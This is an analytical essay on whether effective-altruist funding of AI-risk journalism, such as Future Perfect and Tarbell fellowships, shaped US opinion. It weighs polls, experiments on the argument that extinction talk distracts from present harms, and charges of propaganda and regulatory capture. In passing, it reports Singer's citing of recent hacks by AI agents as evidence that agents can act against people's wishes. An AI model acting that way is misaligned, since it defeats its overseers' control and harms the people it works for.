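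Concern about jobs appears in almost every survey. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, seven in ten people said AI would reduce job opportunities, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links young people's growing worry to the same fear. Even when Quinnipiac asked about threats to humanity in September, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, the AI safety movement's central scenario.

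Using AI can also make people worried about it. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age probably accounts for part of the difference, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to have this concern.

The best measure of agenda-setting is how people rank AI against other issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument in the early summer of 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely,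 which is close to the 6% among all voters.

If the donors aimed to put AI risk high on the public's agenda, they had not succeeded by June 2026. Events that summer and autumn may have changed this, and asking the same question again now would be more useful than another poll on how concerned people are.

### Who has heard of effective altruism

Hardly any Americans know what effective altruism is, though critics say the movement has changed public opinion about AI risk. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults in early 2025. It estimated that 12% would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a name the researchers had invented. Only about 1% could explain what effective altruism was. Open Philanthropy was familiar to 4% and OpenAI to 62%.

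An earlier YouGov figure of 22% had the same flaw. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* cites a survey in which 19% claimed to know the movement, but only 2.6% still seemed to after the strictest checks. More people may have heard of it since the Trump administration began attacking it by name, though Futrelle (2026) still thought in September of that year that the vast majority had not (*What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*).

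So the public can't be worrying about AI out of deference to effective altruists. Effective altruists could still influence people through the news, because someone can read a Tarbell fellow's article in *Time* without having heard of Tarbell. Rethink Priorities also found that people who had attended certain elite universities were more aware of effective altruism. Editors and congressional aides often attended such universities, and there are far fewer of them to persuade.

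### What AI news is about

Just before Future Perfect opened, most AI news was about business rather than catastrophe, which makes it harder to believe that funded coverage frightened people. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

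Coverage of AI became more anxious after ChatGPT's release. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines from early 2023 and found that warnings of danger were a leading theme. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite that study in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* when they write that alarmist coverage often aligns with existential risk. But a headline that warns of danger may be about exam cheating or job losses rather than existential risk.

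Neither study gives the share of American AI stories since 2022 that concern extinction, which is the number that matters most to this argument. The *Washington Examiner*'s review of Tarbell fellows' stories doesn't help, because it didn't count them. The total could change severalfold depending on whether it includes stories such as a profile of Sam Altman with one sentence on extinction, so it makes sense to report separate figures for stories mainly about catastrophic risk and stories that mention it.

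YouGov asked Britons in 2023 what first came to mind when they thought about AI, which gives a rough idea of what readers took from the coverage. Even with the extinction statement in the headlines, 17% thought of an apocalypse and 52% thought of everyday matters such as jobs and society.

### A study that could settle the first claim

Researchers could test whether Tarbell fellows changed the news by comparing their host newsrooms with similar outlets before and after a fellow arrives. They would also have to track readers' views to find out whether the coverage changed anyone's mind.

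The best comparison group would be newsrooms that applied for a fellow and did not get one, since an outlet that wants an AI reporter is probably about to write more on AI anyway. Researchers would survey regular readers of both groups in the summer, before the fellows start, and again the following spring. They would first ask readers to name the country's most important issues, without mentioning AI, and then ask about particular dangers. If the two groups of outlets had followed the same trend for a year or two beforehand, a gap that opened after September would be hard to attribute to national news. Tarbell could make the result much stronger by choosing at random whenever two suitable newsrooms want the same fellow.

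The effect on public opinion would probably be small. Suppose a fellow raises the share of an outlet's AI stories that mention catastrophic risk by three percentage points, and a regular reader sees 50 of the outlet's AI stories in a year. That reader would see 1.5 more stories that mention catastrophic risk. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading five headlines at one sitting raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If each story has a fifth of that effect and the effect lasts all year, which is a generous assumption, the fellow's work would raise the reader's rating by about 0.08 points.

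If readers' answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, researchers would need about 3,500 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a shift, and more in practice because readers of the same outlet resemble each other. Such a study would be expensive but possible. A shift this small suggests that one fellow is unlikely to frighten an outlet's readers, let alone a country. A fellow who breaks a story that every other outlet then covers could have a far larger effect, but this design would miss it because the comparison group would read the story too.

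### The case that extinction talk crowds out present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, focuses on the people AI already hurts, including badly paid workers who label training data and people whom biased systems misidentify. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, she and three people who had written the paper with her replied that the harms come from what companies are choosing to do now. They wanted rules requiring companies to be open about their systems and accountable for the results. Gebru thinks that talk of a machine that might one day act for itself obscures who is responsible today.

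The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, objects that if trillions of future lives are at stake, as the movement claims, almost any injustice that doesn't threaten human survival looks small, and people can always tell its victims to wait. Gebru and Torres argued in 2024 that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence is itself the mistake because, unlike a system with a defined job, a system that is supposed to do everything can't be properly tested.

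Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told Politico in 2023 that people were pushing long-term risk in Washington as "the only thing we should care about". He wanted to know what the predictions were based on and how likely they were to come true.

Some of the worry about crowding out present harms predates ChatGPT. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one humanities scholar said that books such as Nick Bostrom's make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", which doesn't mean that the greatest risk lies there. After 2023, official bodies raised the worry too. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, although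 it did not rule out catastrophe. The paper adds that even the usual list of present harms reflects the concerns of rich countries and neglects AI's effects in the global South.

The critics are right that a law against losing control of a future system does nothing for someone whom a biased program has just turned down for a job. Whether passing that law makes a law against biased hiring programs less likely is a separate, causal question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the distraction argument on this point. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. The paper replies that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and that more investment need not mean less attention to present harms.

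Others reject the idea that existential risk should be discussed only after present harms. In 2023, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to spend some time on extinction, but it doesn't establish how much, and the critics object to the amount.

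### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument on readers in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential risk. A second group read about immediate risks and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they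 would matter.

The existential headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms also rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18, whereas it should have fallen if the critics were right about readers. In the third, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

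One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

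Polls also show no trade-off between concern about extinction and concern about present harms. Between March and June 2025, as concern about extinction rose in YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans very concerned about misleading deepfakes also rose, from 58% to 63%. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

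These experiments measure how people who take surveys online respond to five headlines, probably within minutes. Years of coverage could have a different effect. A more basic limit is that people can rate every danger highly, whereas a Senate committee has limited days for hearings and a foundation that funds one project has less money for the next. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, accepting the result for individuals but leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

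### Lawmakers' time and funders' money

Gebru and Venkatasubramanian worried mostly about institutions, where the record is mixed. Only one of Chuck Schumer's nine Senate forums in 2023 was about "doomsday scenarios", and Congress has not enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. This is evidence against the idea that concern about extinction has pushed present harms off the federal agenda.

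California is a better example for the critics. Scott Wiener spent much of two years on bills about catastrophic risk, and the legislative staff who worked on them could have worked on something else. But California also passed laws on deepfakes and digital replicas of performers in 2024, while his first bill was before the legislature. A researcher could test for a trade-off by counting hearings, bills and staff assignments in several legislatures and checking whether work on present harms fell where work on catastrophic risk grew. The researcher would also need to measure total work on AI, because legislators who are frightened by catastrophic risk can end up spending more time on all AI issues.

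Whether philanthropic funding for AI safety crowds out work on present harms depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, malaria charities would probably gain more than groups that audit hiring software. Crowding out is more likely at universities and government agencies, which may create a post in AI safety instead of one in algorithmic fairness.

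## The charge of propaganda, and the replies

Some Trump officials and technology executives call funded coverage of AI risk propaganda, and so do some socialists and people who fear AI themselves, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. Whether the charge is true is a separate question from whether the coverage changed anyone's mind, since propaganda can fail to persuade people and they can also be frightened by honest reporting.

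### Four tests

Edward Bernays, the American publicist who wrote *Propaganda* in 1928, used the word for almost any organised attempt to win people over. By that standard Future Perfect is propaganda, and so is a campaign for seat belts. A narrower definition is more useful here: propaganda is organised persuasion that makes it hard for people to judge the message for themselves. A reader can look for four signs of it:

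- The source is concealed, so that readers cannot easily find out who paid.
- The sponsor directs the content. Dictating a conclusion is a stronger form of this than choosing a subject.
- The writers are indifferent to truth, repeating claims that the evidence has overtaken and leaving errors uncorrected.
- The sponsor or editor suppresses contrary views by keeping out people who disagree, or by punishing them.

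One sign alone is weak evidence of propaganda. An advertiser directs every word of an advertisement, but few readers mistake it for news. An anonymous pamphlet can be accurate and fair. The first two signs usually leave records, such as grants and contracts. Judging the other two requires reading the work.

### A coordinated network

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, supplied the best-known figures for this charge. In December 2023 she traced about half a billion dollars that a few donors linked to effective altruism had given to organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She later put the total above $1 billion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI czar, used her research in November 2025 to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money"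 (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

The total grew mostly because of one donation. In a post quoted in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier summaries of public data, which gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted $665 million at the Future of Life Institute. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* identifies this as a cryptocurrency gift that Vitalik Buterin made in 2021. It accounts for more than half of the lower of the two corrected totals. It is hard to call the gift effective altruist money, and because the institute can spend it over many years, its size is a poor measure of how much the institute has spent on persuasion.

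The rest of the total covers far more than persuasion. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes university laboratories as well as campaign groups and blogs. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gave about $409 million for work on AI and other catastrophic risks in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and much of that paid for technical research. The Tarbell Center's recorded grants for 2022 to 2026 total about $26 million, less than 3% of $1 billion. That figure understates the money for persuasion, because Coefficient also funds media under "capacity-building", a heading that includes training programmes and shared offices. Even so, describing the whole $1 billion as propaganda is misleading, because the total includes funding for experiments on language models.

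Weiss-Blatt has better evidence for calling the field "top down". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and together they are paying all $63 million that it recommended. Both also support Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund whose evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander, so some of the best-known writers on AI risk help decide which organisations in the field get money.

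Shared funding can make one opinion look like several. If a reporter quotes three groups that agree, and one donor supports all three, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Reporters can address this by looking up who funds their sources. But shared funding does not imply central control. The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted that their 2026 round caused "backlash from some Evaluators" and that some recommended projects never received grants, which seems unlike a disciplined campaign. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and sympathises with it, told Roytburg that the field is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest.

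Sacks also needed to show that the money changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, including how far the government controls the news, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of grants. Adelstein replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concern.

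Sacks has interests of his own. He is a partner at the investment firm Craft Ventures and has long favoured light regulation. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, notes that he now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Of the council's 13 members, 12 are executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI.

### Advice to keep quiet about AI

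The best evidence of concealment is in effective altruists' own forum posts. Weiss-Blatt collected several for Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, drawing on Mollie Gleiberman's dissertation. In 2011 an influential member of Giving What We Can approved of a careers group that talked about "lives saved" in public and kept existential risk for "hardcore members". In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities, himself included, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising organisation prioritised long-term causes, but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

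Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned from the first day to mislead donors and recruits. The posts don't prove such a plan, but they show several prominent people recommending that newcomers hear about malaria first and AI later. Some members objected at the time. One said in 2017 that the "wink, nod" approach disturbed them, and a 2019 guide advised members to mention a wide range of causes so nobody would feel deceived.

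The poverty work was not just a front, however, because it receives more money than keeping up appearances would require. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), Coefficient Giving put its support for the global health programmes that GiveWell recommends, such as mosquito nets and vaccines, at $4.5 billion over three years. The $1 billion for 2026 matches what Coefficient plans to spend on catastrophic risks that year.

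The old posts also don't fit the charge against the journalism well. They advised saying little about AI in public, whereas Piper argued the case openly in her 2018 explainer, which the *EA Handbook* gave to newcomers. Critics could plausibly answer that the movement changed its strategy once AI sounded less strange, but it was no longer hiding its beliefs if it was arguing for them in Vox.

Humans First, a campaign outside journalism, is a harder case. It asks for careful regulation of AI, and its public face is Amy Kremer, a longtime supporter of Donald Trump. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced the campaign's origins to effective altruists and asked whether Kremer was their "witting or unwitting" conservative front. If effective altruists created the campaign and hid their role from the people they wanted to persuade, it would meet the first test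 more clearly than anything at Vox. Conservatives could still have their own reasons for joining it.

### Who gains from regulation

Regulatory capture is regulation that ends up serving the firms it should restrain. In AI, the argument is that safety rules carry fixed costs, because even a small company needs lawyers, auditors and compliance staff. If these cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while one with $50 million spends 20%. Large developers may therefore welcome rules that keep out competitors, and their shareholders benefit too. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future rivals. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Sacks's harsher version, a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

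Anthropic is the obvious target of the charge because it sells AI, asks for regulation and has old ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei replied in October 2025 that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. This is a good answer to the simple version of the argument, that Anthropic wants regulation in order to get rid of small developers.

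A company may still benefit from regulation in subtler ways. It can support mild rules to head off stricter ones, or ask for rules that it already follows and its large rivals do not. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which *Transformer* criticised as too weak, fits the first motive better than a plan to crush start-ups. On the other hand, Pirate Wires (2026), a publication hostile to effective altruism, reported that shortly before planned share offerings that would make many of them rich, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the White House to slow their companies down. A slowdown then could have cost them a lot of money.

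The funders have a separate answer. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that by default it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in and will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's policy grants do not affect the value of its own holdings. The foundation confirmed this in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). According to Manifund, Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

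This is a more convincing safeguard than a promise to act fairly, because it removes the profit. But it covers only the funders' future investments, and only by default. It doesn't cover Moskovitz's older Anthropic stake, which is now in a nonprofit vehicle, or gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff. TNW, a technology news site, points out that AI safety money from founders, employees and company budgets all originates in the same handful of companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that philanthropy should pay for guardrails partly because "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". His organisation will find it harder to fund independent guardrails if its new donors are the companies' largest shareholders.

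Even a proven financial motive would not show that the warnings are false. Makers of smoke alarms profit from laws that require them, but house fires are still a real danger. A motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, in this case with people who own no shares in AI companies.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Shyam Sankar's version of the charge is about power rather than profit. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), which *The Free Press* published in mid-September, he called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He argued that its philosophy of counting everyone's interests equally leaves no reason to put America, or even humanity, first. He compared those who warn of catastrophe to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. In his view, they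 want to restrict ordinary Americans' access to the most important technology of the century.

Within a day or so, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described the posts as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

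A memo by a Trump political adviser was soon circulating in the White House, and Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who "built the network". Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials concern what people call themselves now, so they don't disprove the early staff's documented ties to the movement. Those ties don't make Dario Amodei one of its founders, though.

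Sankar and the Pentagon both have a stake in the dispute. Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military and would be affected by limits on its use. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic over a contract worth roughly $200 million. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful purposes", while the company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, he was also criticising a supplier that had refused his terms.

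"Unseen" is an exaggeration, since Coefficient publishes a database of its grants and its leaders give interviews. But the word has some basis, because Manifund found that the database omits several very large AI grants that Coefficient announced elsewhere, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. A critic who relied on the database would underestimate Coefficient's spending on AI.

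Sankar's best point is that nobody elected the staff of Coefficient Giving, and voters cannot remove them if they are wrong about AI. That would be true even if nothing were secret. It is also true of every large foundation, and of the executives who decide how fast to build AI, including Palantir's. The usual remedy is for elected legislators to decide which rules to adopt after hearing from both foundations and companies. Effective altruists who ask Congress for a law are following that process. The comparison with Lenin would better fit a group that tried to impose its rules without asking Congress.

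Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing on poverty helped inspire the movement, replied in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026). He wrote that donors following GiveWell's advice had given $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also argued that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI systems might not do what people wanted, and that the recent hacks by AI agents had proved them right.

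The record on malaria answers the memo's claim that the movement neglects human beings. It is less relevant to Sankar's complaint, since people can save lives in Africa and still have too much influence in Washington. Singer's point about the hacks is stronger, because it concerns whether the warnings were true. The hacks are evidence that AI agents can act against people's wishes, but not that they are likely to cause extinction. Singer also wrote that effective altruists had "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for slower development, so he credits the movement with more influence than Anthropic's leaders do.

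He cited *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with effective altruism approve of it. Few Americans can explain what the movement is, so that group is small and unusual, though the administration's attacks have probably made it larger. Forlini noted that concern about AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, citing a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

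The campaign itself does poorly on the four tests. The Defense Department posted openly, so the public knew the source, but officials plainly directed the message. Trump's "hoax" claim is also hard to reconcile with his administration's decision to make frontier developers hire outside safety auditors. Officials who thought the danger was invented would have little reason to require audits.

### Critics on the left and in the safety movement

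Left-wing critics reject Trump's attack but criticize effective altruism on other grounds. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published by *The New Republic* in October, argued that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the movement because it justified the antisocial oligarchy they wanted to build. Futrelle, in *The Nation*, thought the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained of.

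The argument has some force. Effective altruism holds that making a fortune can be good if the money goes to the right causes, and it lets the donor choose those causes, which a tax would not. Bankman-Fried, who became rich in order to give, is the usual example of where this can lead. But a philosophy that calls for giving away most of one's wealth is an odd choice for a billionaire who just wants to keep it, since the view that markets reward merit offers reassurance without calling for any giving.

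Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), by Jacob Davis, claims that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This is wrong for Coefficient as a whole, since GiveWell's programmes alone will receive about half of its expected giving for 2026. It is closer to the truth for AI safety, where donors pay for training, fellowships and offices for people who already belong to the movement or soon will. A field with few specialists has to train some, but people who depend on the same few donors for their salaries have less reason to say that the problem is smaller than the donors think.

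*Jacobin* and *The Nation* are openly left-wing and oppose the power of billionaires generally. Gyauch-Lewis has worked for the Revolving Door Project, which has campaigned against the abundance agenda that Coefficient also funds. These critics would probably dislike a movement of wealthy donors whatever it believed about AI, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

People worried about AI have the opposite complaint from Sankar's. In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take over. The essay appeared in *AI Frontiers*, a publication of the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy once funded the center, which competes with effective altruist groups for leadership of the safety movement. Émile Torres objects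 to both effective altruism and Anthropic. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres called the company "basically an EA organization" and warned that its share offering would send billions of dollars to the movement.

Sankar thinks effective altruists will strangle the industry, while Williams thinks they cannot restrain it. How funded groups act when Anthropic and the safety movement disagree can help decide between these views. *Transformer* attacked Anthropic's bill even though its main funder is Coefficient, which is evidence against Williams's view. But this is one case, and criticizing a bill is less risky for a newsletter than campaigning to stop the company's next model would be.

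Williams and Torres are right to treat effective altruism and the AI companies as closely connected, but both can make the movement sound more uniform than it is. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in the movement, argues that people can worry about advanced AI without sharing the beliefs about remaking humanity that Torres attributes to the whole network. Accepting a Tarbell fellowship implies even less agreement with the movement.

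### Industry money in journalism

AI companies spend heavily on journalism too. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI has doubled its support for a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. The new $10 million is half cash and half credit for OpenAI's products. The programme has put full-time AI engineers in 11 American news organisations for two years each. OpenAI has also renewed its funding for the American Journalism Project's product and AI studio, which helps local newsrooms.

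These engineers build tools and do not report on AI. One at *The Philadelphia Inquirer* made a chatbot that searches the paper's archive. OpenAI's influence is less direct than Tarbell's because nobody it pays for writes about its competitors or critics. But the money can make a newsroom dependent on a company it covers. The *Inquirer*'s technology chief said he would "much rather" process old photographs with OpenAI's credits than with his own budget. An editor deciding whether to run a damaging story about OpenAI may know that, even if the company never contacts the newsroom about the story.

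Safety groups have begun to pay influencers, as companies do to promote their AI products. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, drew just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Paying for a video on a chosen subject is more direct than funding a reporter who answers to an outside editor. Whether such a video is propaganda depends a good deal on whether viewers can see that it is sponsored.

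None of this answers the charge against effective altruist donors. If a fellow's article conceals who paid the fellow, the reader still does not know, even though OpenAI gives grants to other newsrooms. Sponsors with opposite interests do not necessarily produce balanced coverage, because they may fund different subjects and leave others uncovered. The comparison does show that Sacks's picture of one-sided "propaganda money" is incomplete, and it lets readers ask whether a critic applies the same standard to both sides.

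### Applying the tests to the journalism

In the table, "yes" means that the work fits the description of propaganda on that test.

| Test | Future Perfect | Tarbell fellowships | Unfunded columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed source | Mostly no | Partly | No |
| Directed content | Broad subject only | Subject and choice of reporters | No |
| Indifference to truth | No, despite errors | No evidence | No, despite some missing context |
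| Suppression of contrary views | No, though sceptics got little room in 2018 | No evidence, though early recruitment favoured the worried | No |

Future Perfect announced its outlook when it opened, and Vox has named its donors, so readers could allow for bias, although a list of donors would not reveal McClave's investment in Anthropic. Future Perfect's 2018 explainer claimed more agreement among experts than it could support, but Vox later softened the article's most frightening sentence, which writers who don't care about truth seldom do. Piper's interview with Bankman-Fried, published while he was a donor, is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the section existed to protect its sponsors.

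The Tarbell fellowships come closer to fitting the charge, mainly because of disclosure. Tarbell only asks host newsrooms to tell readers about its support, and NBC did so late. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a fiercely partisan attack, makes a better argument that Tarbell steers coverage than most of the critics in government do. By its calculation, Tarbell's separate grants for individual stories average more than $7,600 each. Outside judges score the proposals, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree but do not see articles before publication. The author replies that a funder who chooses which stories to pay for doesn't need to edit them.

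Funding does influence which subjects reporters cover, and a firewall cannot prevent that. It has less influence over their conclusions, because a reporter can take the money and find that a company behaved well. The article also says readers have "no way of knowing" about the funding, but it opens by quoting the notice that discloses it. Stories paid for by these grants carry that notice. The complaint is fairer for the fellowships, where a reader may see only the reporter's name and the newspaper's logo.

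Suppression would be the most serious finding, and the evidence for it comes from outside the newsrooms. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a *Politico* report on effective altruists in Washington, one sceptical researcher asked for anonymity for fear of losing funding. Funders can cause that fear without threatening anyone, and people who keep quiet because of it leave no record. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant over a researcher's public statements, which it called "objectionable". The fund says it wants to avoid funding work that would inflame the debate and people who advocate violence. That policy is more likely to exclude extreme alarm about AI than doubt about its risks.

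Open Philanthropy has also paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it held an essay contest on AI and gave its two first prizes, of $50,000 each, to sceptical entries. In one, three economists argued that interest rates showed markets did not expect transformative AI soon. In the other, Quintin Pope rejected a popular argument that uses human evolution to predict a sudden loss of control over AI. A contest can't reassure a researcher who depends on the next grant, but a funder trying to suppress doubt would probably not have invited it publicly.

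Columns by writers without effective altruist funding have no hidden sponsor, and nobody outside the publication directs them. Klein should have mentioned that his main statistic and one of his experts came from the same source, but he cited the figure accurately and later gave Narayanan, who argued the other side, a long interview. A columnist can be biased, careless or wrong without being a propagandist. Calling such columns propaganda because effective altruists agree with them would extend the word to any opinion with a rich supporter.
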